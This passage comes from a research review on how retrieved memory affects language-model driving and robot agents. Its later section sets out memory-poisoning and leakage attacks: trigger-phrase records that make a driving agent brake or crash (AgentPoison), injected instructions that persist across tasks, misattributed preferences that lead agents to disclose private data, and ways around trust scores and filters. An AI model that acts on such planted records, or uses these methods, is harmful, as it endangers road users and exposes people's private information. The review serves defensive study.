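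Pu and colleagues tested CounterMem with two kinds of agent on 12 sets of tasks. It improved all 24 results, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. In four of the six subject areas, they also compared CounterMem with versions that lacked either testing or storage. The gains below are over the same agents without CounterMem.

| Version | Gain for first agent | Gain for second agent |
|---|---|---|
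| Stores untested corrections | 5.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Tests corrections but doesn't store them | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Tests and stores corrections | 18.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Same corrections, shuffled between situations | −1.1 points | −0.9 points |

Testing made a much clearer difference here than in XMind. The last row shows that even tested corrections are useless or slightly harmful when they are applied to the wrong decision. On tasks designed to look like the old one but require a different answer, 11.8% of the selected records made the outcome worse. Removing the conditions for reuse raised that share to 34.2%.

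The experiments don't compare the trained selector with a fixed rule, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from learning when to use memory. Transferring the approach to a car would also be difficult. Running a corrected database query is enough to check that it returns the right people, but a driving simulation can only estimate what other road users would have done. The selector would also have to learn from simulated failures, because trying harmful records in real traffic would be dangerous.

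### Adapting memory to the current step

A household robot may receive all its memories at the start of a task, before it is clear which ones it will need. Advice about finding a lettuce is useful at first, but distracting once the robot has the lettuce and has to wash it. *MemCompiler* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model that selects and rewrites the relevant advice at each step.

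This model, the compiler, receives the retrieved memories, the current view and a short account of the robot's progress, including completed and remaining steps, known object locations and other relevant facts. The compiler can give advice, update the account, do both or neither. In one case, when the robot was stuck in a loop, the compiler generated an instruction not to pick up the banana again and to go elsewhere. The compiler can also pass on 16 vectors with visual and spatial information that is hard to put into words.

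On 134 simulated household tasks described in text, a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, gave these results:

| How the model received memories | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 46.27% |
| All at the start | 35.03% |
| Advice compiled at each step, text only | 78.93% |
| Advice compiled at each step, text and vectors | 82.16% |

The model did worse with all the memories supplied at the start than with none. A measure of its attention to the memories fell by 86.7% over the first 30 steps, while its attention to compiled advice stayed steady.

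However, the comparison doesn't isolate the timing of the advice. Ding and colleagues trained the compiler on thousands of household tasks, first with examples from stronger models and then with rewards for success. The compiler may have learned how to do such tasks and passed this knowledge on regardless of what the memory contained. Running the trained compiler with an empty memory would have tested this, but they don't report doing so.

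The method reportedly cuts the delay per step by 60%, from 0.30 to 0.12 seconds, but this excludes the compiler's 0.093 seconds. With the compiler included, the delay is 0.213 seconds, a 29% reduction.

Ding and colleagues tested four existing memory systems that supply everything at the start on four open models, with two sets of tasks for each model. Memory lowered the success rate in 11 of the 32 combinations, all involving the two older Qwen-2.5 models, which have 14 and 32 billion weights. A newer model with 27 billion weights improved every time. Ding and colleagues attribute the harm from these fixed memories largely to small models' limited ability to ignore irrelevant text, but the results don't follow size closely. The ability to use memories may depend more on how developers trained the model.

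Small details in the records can also cause the damage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, tested Qwen-2.5-14B on 134 tasks from the same household benchmark, with a different set-up. The model completed 72.4% of the tasks without retrieved memories and 20.1% with full records of earlier successes. Cutting the records from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 23.1%. Some records used commands from an older version of the task, and correcting the wording in 19 of 877 lines, while keeping the records at full length, raised the success rate to 82.1%.

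Long memories supplied at the start can therefore work well if their instructions still fit the agent's controls. A software update that renames one of a car's or robot's actions, or changes its effect, could make old records harmful even if their lessons remain true. Li and colleagues replace commands using a fixed list of tested substitutions and leave unfamiliar ones unchanged, so someone still has to find and check each new mismatch.

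Stronger models may need less help from memory. In tests on coding agents, *REM* (2026) found that memory helped moderately capable models but lowered the strongest models' scores by several percentage points. It recommends a short trial of each model without memory before deciding when to give it memory. A robot maker would need to repeat that trial after replacing the model, since records that helped the old one could make the new one perform worse.

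## Does remembering past experience make an agent drive better?

The first claims that driving agents benefit from experience were also based on trials with and without memory. Wen and colleagues found that DiLu never completed a 30-second drive without any records. With 40 records, it succeeded in 70% of drives, close to the 69% that a reinforcement-learning system achieved after 600,000 practice drives.

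Fu, Lei and colleagues (2024) also reported a large gain from memory in *LimSim++*, a platform that connects language models to simulated city and motorway traffic. On one route, an agent running on GPT-3.5 reached its destination in 50% of drives without memory and 100% with it. Its driving score, which combines safety, comfort and efficiency, rose by 37.8%, from 64.7 to 89.2. The memory held ten records, and the agent retrieved three at each decision.

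Those records came from earlier drives, apparently on the same route, and experts had corrected the mistakes in them. In one of the failed drives, the agent stopped well short of a junction without traffic lights and waited until time ran out. With memory, it drove through. The result shows that expert corrections can fix known mistakes, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would drive on new roads.

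Neither study shows why the records helped. Retrieved records contain lessons, but they also lengthen the input and give the model examples of how to reason and answer. Each study also used a small collection of records, and another might have worked less well.

### One planner with different memories

Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They used HighwayEnv, the simulator from DiLu's tests, with the same actions and one decision a second. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made each decision from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. They changed only the memory and kept the model, scene descriptions and basic instructions the same.

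Each memory was based on a warmup pool of eight practice drives. Jia and Li then froze it and tested the agent on 100 other drives in which traffic merges at a motorway ramp. Every version of the agent faced the same 100 starting situations. They compared five ways of using experience:

- **DiLu port:** their own re-implementation of DiLu, which finds past scenes with similar descriptions.
- **Grid port:** a re-implementation based on RESPOND's 15 risk levels.
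- **TG-Mem:** a new memory that stores short episodes as graphs.
- **Rulebook:** up to eight rules that a language model distils from the practice drives. The planner receives all of them at every decision.
- **Recent history:** the agent's last few observations from the current drive, with nothing from earlier drives.

TG-Mem, short for Temporal-Graph Memory, is the most elaborate of these. Its graphs contain the agent's car, other vehicles, lanes and hazards. Some links describe positions, such as "ahead of" or "merging into", and others describe how things change from one moment to the next. To compare the present situation q with a stored episode e, the program calculates

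s(q, e) = α × structural similarity + β × temporal similarity

where α and β add up to 1. Both similarities depend on how many labels the two graphs share. Suppose the present scene has the agent's car, two other vehicles and two lanes, while the stored scene has the agent's car, one other vehicle and two lanes. They share four of five labels, an overlap of 0.8. The structural similarity averages this with the overlap in positional links. Two scenes can therefore match well even if the gaps and speeds differ.

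The table shows the results for the first warmup pool, including a further comparison with irrelevant filler text. "Safe and swift" means the car avoided a collision, finished in time and averaged at least 90% of the speed of the agent without memory.

| Added to the planner's input | No collision | Safe and swift | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% | 24.2 m/s |
| DiLu port | 67% | 67% | 25.6 m/s |
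| TG-Mem | 66% | 45% | 23.2 m/s |
| Grid port | 14% | 14% | 29.0 m/s |
| Recent history | 75% | 31% | 22.5 m/s |
| Irrelevant filler | 80% | 29% | 22.3 m/s |

On their own, the first three rows would suggest that memory helps. In 24 of the 100 situations, only the agent with TG-Mem avoided a collision, and in nine, only the agent without memory did. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For the DiLu port, the counts were 34 and 18, with a corrected probability of about 7%. The two memories performed almost equally well, although TG-Mem used nearly four times as many tokens.

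### Text with no lessons in it

The filler was unrelated to the situation and gave no advice, yet the agent did significantly better with it than with either memory. Longer input can evidently change how this model drives, regardless of the text's content.

However, this filler was longer than the text that TG-Mem gave the planner. TG-Mem used about 1,040 tokens per decision, but that included a separate model call that turned the scene into a graph, and the planner received only about 320. With about 320 tokens of filler, the agent avoided collisions in 73% of drives, too close to TG-Mem's 66% to show a difference.

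The wording also mattered. Four kinds of filler produced results between 59% and 80%, a wider spread than the 15 or 16 points gained from the memories. Removing a note that the text was safe to ignore lowered results by five percentage points with one kind of content and 24 with another. Filler didn't always help. When Jia and Li added it to the DiLu port's records, the success rate was between 26% and 30% in the three pools they tried. These results show that a test against an empty prompt can't establish that the lessons in a memory caused an improvement. They don't support adding random text to a car's instructions.

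### Why slowing down scores 98%

Jia and Li also tried replacing the memory with a one-sentence instruction to drive defensively and prefer slowing down when uncertain. The agent avoided collisions in 98% of drives, but it chose to slow down 99.9% of the time, so it had in effect stopped making decisions. A program that always slows down, with no language model, also scored 98%.

This works because of how the test is set up. Braking early leaves more room where the two streams of traffic meet, and the drive ends once the car has passed the ramp. The car also keeps moving, averaging 21 metres a second (76 km/h) even when the program always chose "slow down". A program that never changed speed always crashed, and one that tried to keep a safe gap crashed in 60% of drives.

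The filler probably helped in a similar way. It raised the share of "slow down" choices early in the drive from 33% to 45%. Jia and Li treat this as a pattern in the agent's behaviour, since they didn't establish why filler makes the model slow down more often.

The safe-and-swift measure counts a collision-free drive only if its average speed is at least 90% of the average for the agent without memory. That agent averaged 24.2 metres a second, so the threshold is 21.8. Always slowing down gives an average speed just below this. The filler drops from first place in the table to fifth, and the DiLu port comes first because all its collision-free drives were fast enough.

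The results depend heavily on the 90% threshold. At 85%, the minimum would be 20.6 metres a second, and many of the slow drives would probably pass. The measure also doesn't count near misses, and the DiLu port followed other vehicles unusually closely when it achieved its gain. A fair ranking would need to report collisions, progress and safety margins separately.

### The luck of the warmup pool

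The results above come from a single set of eight practice drives. Jia and Li repeated the procedure with nine more non-overlapping sets. With these, the agent avoided collisions in 11% to 37% of drives using the DiLu port and 8% to 48% using TG-Mem, compared with 51% without memory. The first set gave the best results of the ten with both memory systems.

Each memory therefore beat no memory in only one pool out of ten. To see how surprising this is, suppose that a memory from a random pool is equally likely to help or to harm. Ten pools can then produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. One sequence has no wins, and ten have exactly one, since the single win can fall in any of the ten pools. The probability of at most one win is

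(1 + 10) / 1,024 = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%. If memory helped in more than half of all pools, the probability would be even lower.

This sign test uses only the direction of each result. On average, each memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly 10 to 30 points. Without the first pool, the average rate was about 27% for both.

The test treats the 51% for the agent without memory as exact, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from 41% to 61%. If the true figure were 41%, TG-Mem's 48% would count as a second win, and the probability of at most two wins is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. The DiLu port's result would not change, because its second-best pool reached only 37%. That 37% is also below the 40% of drives that were safe and swift without memory, so counting progress wouldn't have given the DiLu port any more wins.

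A memory built from eight drives may contain mostly bold or mostly timid decisions, and the planner tends to copy what it retrieves. In another test described below, the DiLu port crashed in every dangerous drive with one memory pool and ran out of time in every drive with another.

More practice reduced the role of luck. When Jia and Li filled the DiLu port's memory from eight drives, the port scored 67% in one pool and 28% in another. With 40 drives, it scored 54% and 60%, but neither of these scores differed reliably from the score without memory. Better selection of records might help more, since strict filtering helped the driving agent of Xiong and colleagues. In Jia and Li's eight-drive test, removing the port's selection of records lowered its score in the first pool from 67% to 49%.

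### Distilling the drives into rules

The rulebook did not work reliably across pools. With it, the agent avoided collisions in 97% to 98% of drives in the first five pools. Before testing five new pools, Jia and Li wrote down that a single result below the best filler's would disprove the idea that the rulebook works regardless of the pool. In the new pools, the agent avoided collisions in 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23% of drives.

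The rulebook's average over all ten pools is still about 72%, well above the 51% without memory. But its best results came from slowing down. In the high-scoring pools, the agent chose "slow down" for 78% to 100% of its first five actions, and none of its drives were safe and swift. Across the ten pools, the agent tended to avoid more collisions where it slowed down more often early on, with a rank correlation of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

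An agent that condenses its experience into rules doesn't have to search for past records, so it can't retrieve the wrong one. But the rules can still be bad. A bad rule harms the agent's driving more often than a bad record would, because the agent applies its rules at every decision but uses a record only when the search returns it.

### Tests that should reward memory

An agent merging into traffic can observe everything it needs when it decides, so memory may not help much. Jia and Li therefore built two tests in which the past should matter more. In the first, the agent follows a vehicle that either drives steadily or repeatedly brakes hard and speeds up again. Both types of vehicle look the same at the start.

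In 20 drives behind the braking vehicle, the agent avoided a collision 45% of the time without memory, 95% with the DiLu port and 10% with TG-Mem. With 320 tokens of filler it avoided a collision 80% of the time, which is not clearly worse than 95% in so few drives. The DiLu port did well because the danger is visible in the current scene once the vehicle ahead starts braking, so searching by a description of that scene can find a lesson about slowing down. TG-Mem's broader labels were less useful. But the DiLu port's success rate fell to 10% with a different warmup pool, 5% when the vehicle ahead braked more often, and zero when the starting gap was larger.

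The second test closes this loophole. In the dangerous drives, the vehicle ahead taps its brakes at the fourth and sixth steps and brakes hard just after the eighth, while in the harmless drives it does neither. Between the taps and the hard braking, the current scene looks the same in both cases, so the agent can recognize the danger only from the recent past. The agent must also cover a minimum distance to succeed, so it can't just crawl along. A program given the type of drive can always succeed.

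No version of the agent succeeded in any of the 20 dangerous drives. A better search wouldn't have helped the version with recent history, because the planner's input already included both brake taps when the vehicle ahead braked hard. This version avoided all 20 collisions but never covered the required distance, and it succeeded in only nine of the 20 harmless drives. It became more cautious in general instead of slowing down for the warning and then speeding up again.

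A model trained to use its history might do better. AD-Memo, for example, planned slightly better paths in an open-loop test when it used its own notes. Jia and Li did no training, so their planner had to infer what two taps on the brakes meant.

### How far the results reach

The most important limit is the planner. Jia and Li ran all their decisive comparisons on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by October 2026. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, avoided collisions in at least 90% of merging drives with or without memory, which left little to improve. Strong planners may still benefit from memory in harder traffic, where XMind's planner, GPT-6 Astra, crashed in half its drives when it saw only the current scene.

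The simulator gives the agent exact positions and speeds, so nothing is hidden from view. Each test drive also presents a new traffic situation rather than returning the agent to a familiar place. The study therefore tests whether general driving experience transfers to similar situations, but not whether a car would benefit from remembering things about a particular place that it can't learn from the current scene, such as that vans usually hide the stop line at a certain junction.

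In a separate test, Jia and Li reconstructed 40 real incidents in which a vehicle cut in on a German motorway. The starting positions and speeds came from recordings, but the simulator controlled the traffic from then on. The agent avoided collisions in 87.5% of incidents without memory and in 77.5% to 82.5% with memory, depending on which of the three memories it used. These differences could easily be due to chance.

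The re-implementations also limit the comparison. Errors in an early version of the DiLu port reduced its score to 37.5%, which made TG-Mem look far better than it was. After Jia and Li found and corrected the errors, the two memories tied. The grid port reproduced only about half of the decisions and risk levels that Jia and Li checked against RESPOND, so its 14% result does not measure the performance of the system that Chen and colleagues built.

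Even the direction of the effect depended on how often the agent made decisions. Compared with no memory, the DiLu port changed the collision-free rate by:

- +40 percentage points with one decision every two seconds
- +16 points with one decision a second
- −30 points with three decisions a second

Jia and Li call this test exploratory, with only 20 drives per setting. A difference of 16 points isn't possible between two sets of 20 drives, so the middle figure probably comes from the main test with the first pool. If the other two figures also used that pool, they may depend on what it happened to contain. Still, the pattern matters because most of these experiments use one decision a second, and a real car would have to react faster. When a planner decides less often, each choice lasts longer, so a good example may help more. At three decisions a second, the same advice to slow down or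 speed up could take effect several times before the situation changes. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

### What later positive results leave open

Several other studies since 2025 have reported that retrieved experience improves driving. According to Jia and Li, no earlier paper on driving memory had varied which experiences went into the warmup pool or compared the memory with irrelevant text of the same length.

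*PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest of these results. At each step, its agent retrieves two demonstrations, each with an image, a comment and the path the driver took next. In the test without a chosen driving style, the demonstrations came from a rule-based expert program. On Bench2Drive, which uses the more realistic CARLA simulator, the agent achieved a driving score of 89.0, compared with 85.1 for SimLingo, the model it builds on. It completed 72.3% of routes without an infraction, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo.

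To check whether the extra training explained the gain, Srewa and colleagues gave SimLingo the same training without retrieval. Its driving score stayed at 85.1. The agent with retrieval also drove nearly as fast, relative to surrounding traffic, as the one without it, so driving more cautiously overall is unlikely to explain the gain.

PersonaDrive doesn't report a test with two irrelevant demonstrations or with several separately drawn databases. The first test would be especially useful because the agent trained with two demonstrations, and its score fell to 81.6 when it received only one. Part of its performance may therefore depend on receiving input in the form it was trained on. PersonaDrive also learns from an expert's driving, so it's unclear whether an agent can benefit as much from its own driving.

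*VLADriver-RAG* (2026) describes another driving model that retrieves past scenes. It generally drove better with a larger database, and graph-based search worked better than search by visual similarity. But varying the database's size doesn't show how much the results depend on which scenes it contains. Guo and colleagues didn't test XMind against filler text or a simple instruction to be cautious, and they didn't repeat the draw of the warmup pool. Chen and colleagues had RESPOND choose a new action just before each of 53 recorded cut-ins. In 84.9% of cases, its action led to lower risk than the human driver's. Because this comparison is with a human, it doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

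Research outside driving shows that the content of a memory can matter. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained agents to save notes during long tasks, then interfered with the notes partway through. Erasing them lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points. Replacing them with notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5 points, so text of the same length was not enough to maintain performance. These agents are closer to AD-Memo than to DiLu because they were trained with their memory and their notes concerned the current task.

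### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would keep the planner fixed, as Jia and Li did, and compare a real memory with several alternatives:

| What the planner receives instead | What the comparison with the real memory would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The total effect of adding the memory |
| Records of the same length from unrelated scenes | Whether it matters that the record fits the scene |
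| Irrelevant text of the same length | Whether extra text alone has the same effect |
| One sentence advising caution | Whether the memory does more than make the agent careful |
| The best record, chosen by an expert who knows what will happen | How much a better search could add |

The last row is one of the next steps Jia and Li recommend. If the agent improves with the expert's choice but not with its own search, designers should work on the search. If neither helps, the planner can't use the record, or the memory contains nothing useful. *REM* found a similar result in tests on coding agents, where simply recalling past experience didn't raise the success rate, even when the right experience was supplied.

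The number of warmup pools matters more for precision than the number of test drives per pool. With ten pools, Jia and Li could estimate the average effect only to within about ten percentage points either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of pools, so halving it would take about 40 pools. If pools vary as much as they did here, running only 25 drives in each of those 40 pools would still narrow the uncertainty to about six points, while keeping the total at 1,000 drives for each memory.

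The test situations also need careful selection. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) paired stored memories with tasks for a language agent and measured whether each memory changed the result. The memory made no difference in 84.8% of the 1,157 pairings. It helped in 36.0% of cases when it contained the answer to the task, compared with 6.8% when the task was similar but the memory didn't contain its answer. A driving test on randomly chosen roads could also miss a real benefit, because most scenes are easy with or without memory.

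The experiment should therefore concentrate on situations where the planner sometimes fails, including some where braking is the wrong response, such as joining a motorway from a short slip road. It should also return the car to places with hidden dangers, which HighwayEnv can't do but CARLA could. It should test both a weak and a strong planner, at more than one decision rate. Researchers should decide how to measure collisions, near misses and progress before they see any results.

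Memory would pass the test if, averaged over the pools, the agent had fewer collisions when given the real records than when given unrelated records, filler or the cautious sentence, and made at least as much progress as it did without memory. If the agent did better only in comparison with an empty prompt, the experiment would show that the prompt affects driving, but not that the lessons helped.

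## Can outsiders alter or read the memory, and what protects it?

An outsider can try to change what a planner does by planting false records in the memory it uses. Researchers call this memory poisoning, and it can do more damage than a single false input. If someone dazzles a car's camera and the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the next clear image corrects the mistake. But if the car's memory holds a false record that a junction exit is blocked, the car may brake there on every trip. A car that passes twice a day would retrieve the record about 60 times a month. If 1,000 such cars share the memory, that one record could affect about 60,000 approaches a month.

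Yang and colleagues measured this persistence with MemoryDojo, their benchmark for software agents. An agent does a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. During the first task, it reads a harmful instruction that the attacker never repeats. With a memory system called Graphiti and an instruction optimised to exploit it, the agent obeyed during the first task in 4% of runs and at least once in a later task in 30% of runs. The later tasks gave it more chances to obey, but only because the memory kept the instruction.

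A false record can also lead to more false records. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the last phase of some attacks, in which the agent stores the result of a manipulated action as legitimate experience. Accidental errors spread in much the same way, but an attacker can choose which error to plant.

### Four ways in

| Route | Example for a car or robot | What the attacker needs |
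|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the store | A supplier's stolen account adds driving scenes to the database | Permission to write, or a way around it |
| Content the agent reads or sees | A household robot summarises a web page or reads a label | Control over something the agent will process |
| Another user | A guest talks to the household robot | An ordinary conversation |
| Shared memory | One car uploads a false record and others retrieve it | Influence over one member of the fleet |

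In the last three routes, the agent itself writes the false record, so a password on the database doesn't stop the attack.

Most of the evidence comes from agents that process text. One of the experiments described here included a driving agent that planned from stored driving data, but none involved a physical robot or vehicle.

### The attack on a driving agent

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack called AgentPoison on three agents, including Agent-Driver, the planner that retrieves examples of human driving. They assumed the attacker could write to part of the memory, and added 20 records to a memory of about 23,000. The records linked a particular phrase to a dangerous action, such as a sudden stop, and the agent was meant to use them only when that phrase appeared in its input.

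When the phrase was present, the search returned only poisoned records in 78% to 84% of cases, depending on the language model and the search model. In those cases, the agent chose the dangerous action 65% to 95% of the time. Across all cases with the phrase, the attack achieved its final goal, such as a collision, 55% to 60% of the time. Without the phrase, the agent's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its usual level, so an ordinary driving test would probably have missed the false records.

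Some of those final outcomes may have had other causes. In one set-up, a rival attack filled the search results with poisoned records in only 18.5% of cases but still achieved its goal in 37.8%. Partly poisoned results could explain some of the difference, and the added phrase alone may also have confused the planner. The results table gives no comparable rate for an unattacked agent, so it's hard to say how much of the harm came from memory.

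The attacker also has to both write to the store and later get the phrase into the planner's input. That is harder in a car that describes traffic from its own sensors than in a chatbot that accepts any text. The language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are old, but the search step that the attack exploits is still common.

### Getting past a memory that filters

Many newer memory systems have a language model select and rewrite information before storing it. This is a fairly good defence against AgentPoison. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation and tested it on three such systems, where its success rate was at most 31% and usually close to zero.

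The paper's own attack, designed to survive the rewriting, succeeded 77% to 95% of the time. It needed one conversational turn and one false record among 2,000 ordinary ones. The targets were text agents that answered personal, medical and financial questions. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory merged, updated or dropped records.

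A stronger model may help if it decides what to store. In a test on Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant, Claude Opus 4.6 both stored memories and answered questions, and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. When the same model only answered questions from a memory that another system had filled, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this division of work. Against most other models on Hermes, the attack succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time.

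MemoryDojo shows how much results depend on the design of the memory. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 series of tasks, with instructions optimised for each system.

| Memory system | Stored at least part of the instruction | Retrieved it in later tasks | Obeyed it in later tasks | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
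| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the instruction every time but often didn't return it. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, its store contained the full text, but its search returned only short facts that omitted the instruction. A memory can therefore contain a false record and still do little harm, as long as nobody changes the search.

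A fuller memory also weakened the attack. After about 50 earlier conversations, and with tasks from all four areas mixed, the agents obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs with Memora. A low rate per decision is not very reassuring for a car that makes thousands of decisions a day.

### A true statement about the wrong person

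The attacks described so far plant false or harmful content, which a reviewer might recognise. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is it my preference?* that a true statement can also corrupt an agent's memory. In their tests, an agent reads a post in which another agent accurately quotes its own user's preference for a certain tool. The post correctly names the agent that published it, but the first agent's memory often stores the preference as its own user's.

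Across five memory systems and six language models, this led the agents to choose the attacker's tool in 92.4% of later requests on average. All of them were text agents, on a simulated social platform. The researchers also checked whom each stored record named:

| Memory system | Records stored under the wrong person | Agent followed a misattributed record | Agent followed a correctly attributed record |
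|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 75.7% | 95.6% | 9.1% |
| Hindsight | 99.0% | 92.7% | 8.5% |

The agents largely ignored a preference when the record named the right person, but nearly always followed the same one when the record named their own user.

Checking the content alone therefore fails. GPT-5.6 Luna rated all the posts in five subject areas harmless, with a confidence of at least 0.98, but it flagged every post from an older attack that invents instructions from the user. The harmless ratings were reasonable judgements of the text, because the posts contained no false claims. The error arose when the memory system misidentified "the user".

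Recording the source didn't prevent it either. The platform attached the publishing agent's name to every post and kept it attached during storage and retrieval, but that name didn't necessarily identify whose preference the post described. When Bu and colleagues told three memory systems to label each entry as belonging to their own user or to somebody else, Mem0 mislabeled 92.4% of the entries and the other two mislabeled all of them.

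Something similar could happen in a car without any attacker. A passenger reads out a message from a friend who likes a one-second gap, and the car stores that as the driver's preference, even though nobody has said anything untrue. A safer design would record whose preference it is in a separate field, filled from the account or voice that made the request rather than from the words. The car could also ask the driver to confirm any preference it took from quoted speech or a shared message.

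### Provenance and permission to write

Several defences start by tracking the provenance of each record. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory for software agents that stores four facts with each record: which agent created it, through which interface, how trusted that agent was at the time, and every later change. If an agent turns out to be compromised, an engineer can find everything it wrote. But if a trustworthy robot copies a false claim from a web page, the record names the robot as its creator, so the provenance also has to include what the robot was reading.

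*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to control what happens to a record. It checks a record when an agent writes it, when a search finds it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent is about to reuse it. At the first three points, a fixed formula that adds up eight warning signs helps decide the outcome. The record's source and history carry 44% of the weight, and suspicious wording carries about half.

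The researchers tested groups of eight text agents, three of which belonged to the attacker. This table shows average results for a task about choosing the right action in an app:

| Version of the guard | Tasks completed correctly | Outputs that retrieved poison and failed |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Check at retrieval only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four checks, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

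The first two rows support checking records throughout their life, not only when the agent is about to use them. In the full version, the benchmark used reference answers to check whether each task had ended correctly and passed the result to the guard. A car on the road has no reference answers, so the third row matters more for a car, and its results might be closer to that row.

In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing the check before sharing did the most damage. Correct results fell from 73.6% to 60.0%, and harmful retrievals rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. A fleet operator could similarly let each car write to its own memory but require separate permission before sharing a record with other cars. A false record could still mislead the car that stored it.

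The guard worked better in some tests than in others. In a test of attacks through tools, using Google's Gemma 4 model, 56.1% of outputs still retrieved poison and failed with the guard, compared with 32.3% with a simpler filter. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the guard. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged provenance, or text written to stay below the thresholds, could get past it.

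### Trust that an attacker can earn

Both systems also keep trust scores. MAPLE-Guard scores individual records, adding 0.03 when a task that used the record succeeds and subtracting 0.05 when it fails. A record gains trust as long as more than 62.5% of those tasks succeed. Suppose a false driving record is harmless on nine trips and causes a near miss on the tenth. Its trust still rises by 9 × 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.22. The formula works well for records that fail often, but a car's worst records may cause failures that are rare and severe.

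SuperLocalMemory scores the agents that write the records. In its tests, the score is

trust = α / (α + β)

where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad behaviour. New agents start with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives 0.67. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. In simulations with 200 actions per agent, honest agents ended near 0.95 and an agent that was malicious from the start ended at 0.05.

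A patient attacker did better by behaving well for 100 actions before it began to write contradictory records. Its score then fell from 0.90 to 0.25, which Bhardwaj presents as successful detection. But if every bad action counted equally, the score would have fallen below 0.3 only after about 77 of the 100 bad actions. The simulated attacker also contradicted existing records, which makes it easier to notice than one that writes about junctions no other car has visited.

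Neither kind of score addresses the misattributed preference. The victim's own agent writes that record, and the agent has done nothing to lose trust.

### Comparing, quarantining and rolling back

An agent could check a suspicious record against others before relying on it. If 50 cars report that a junction is clear and one reports that it is blocked, the report of a blockage needs further checking. But the comparison has to include records from outside the search results. Chen and colleagues argue that the AgentPoison attack would defeat a defence that only compares retrieved items with each other, because the search often returns only poisoned ones. Comparing records can also cast doubt on a true report of a rare danger, such as a child running out from between vans, because there may be no other record to support it. If the record describes a personal preference, the best check is to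 ask the person.

Filtering out unnatural text is another option, but it also removes useful records. The strictest filter in the MemPoison tests reduced the attack's success rate to 40%, but the agent then answered only 71% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 86% under the loosest filter.

MAPLE-Guard quarantines suspicious records by making them inactive instead of deleting them, so an engineer could restore one that turns out to be sound. When there was no attack, the guard changed the agents' success rate by −1.5 to +7 percentage points across ten combinations of task and model. Those averages suggest that it does little harm to ordinary work, but they would hardly change if one important warning were wrongly quarantined.

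Engineers who discover a false record also have to deal with whatever the agent wrote under its influence, because deleting the original leaves that in place. In MemoryDojo, copies or rewritten versions appeared in 37% to 63% of the tasks in which the search returned any poisoned record, depending on the memory system.

The engineers could restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, but this would discard everything the agent had learned since. A selective rollback would remove only what the agent wrote after retrieving the false record. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved poison in 93% of later tasks, so a selective rollback would discard nearly as much as a full one, but with Graphiti it would affect 31%. These are estimates from the attack results, since Yang and colleagues leave tests of defences to future work.

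Each of these measures can fail, so a car or robot also needs limits on its actions that hold even when its memory is corrupted.

### Reading the memory through the agent

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists memory leakage and poisoning as threats to robots with long-term memory. An outsider may be able to read the memory without breaking into the store, because the agent already has access and may pass on what it retrieves.

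Bu and colleagues measured this by extending their attack. The victim's memory stored a second misattributed preference in addition to the one for a tool, and it made sending personal details to that tool look helpful. Averaged over all models and memory systems, the agents chose the tool and gave it the private information in 69.6% of requests. In another test, the researchers put an e-mail address, a phone number, an identity number and a software access key into the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash disclosed them in 78% to 100% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 44% to 95%. The attacker didn't have to plant a new preference for each kind of information.

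SuperLocalMemory keeps all its data on the user's own machine, which protects it from a break-in at a cloud provider. Local storage doesn't by itself stop an agent from sending a retrieved record to an outside service. If the memory is stored in a car, a buyer, mechanic or thief may get it along with the vehicle.

### Homes and driving profiles

A household robot's memory can reveal details of people's private lives. LIFE enabled an office robot to say where it had last seen a man's jacket. In a home, the same ability could reveal who visits, what medicine is on the table and when the rooms are empty.

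Storing vectors instead of pictures offers less protection than it seems to. Industrial ReMEmbR's decoder can describe a scene from the uploaded vision tokens alone, so anyone who stole the tokens and had a copy of the decoder could use it to answer questions about the scene. The compressed images the robots also upload would be even easier to use, because the server can turn them back into pictures.

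Driving profiles are smaller but also revealing. MAVERIC closely reproduced a driver's average speed from three numbers, information that would interest an insurer if the driver habitually speeds. A plain-language log can contain health information, as in Talk2Drive's example of a user on the way to urgent care.

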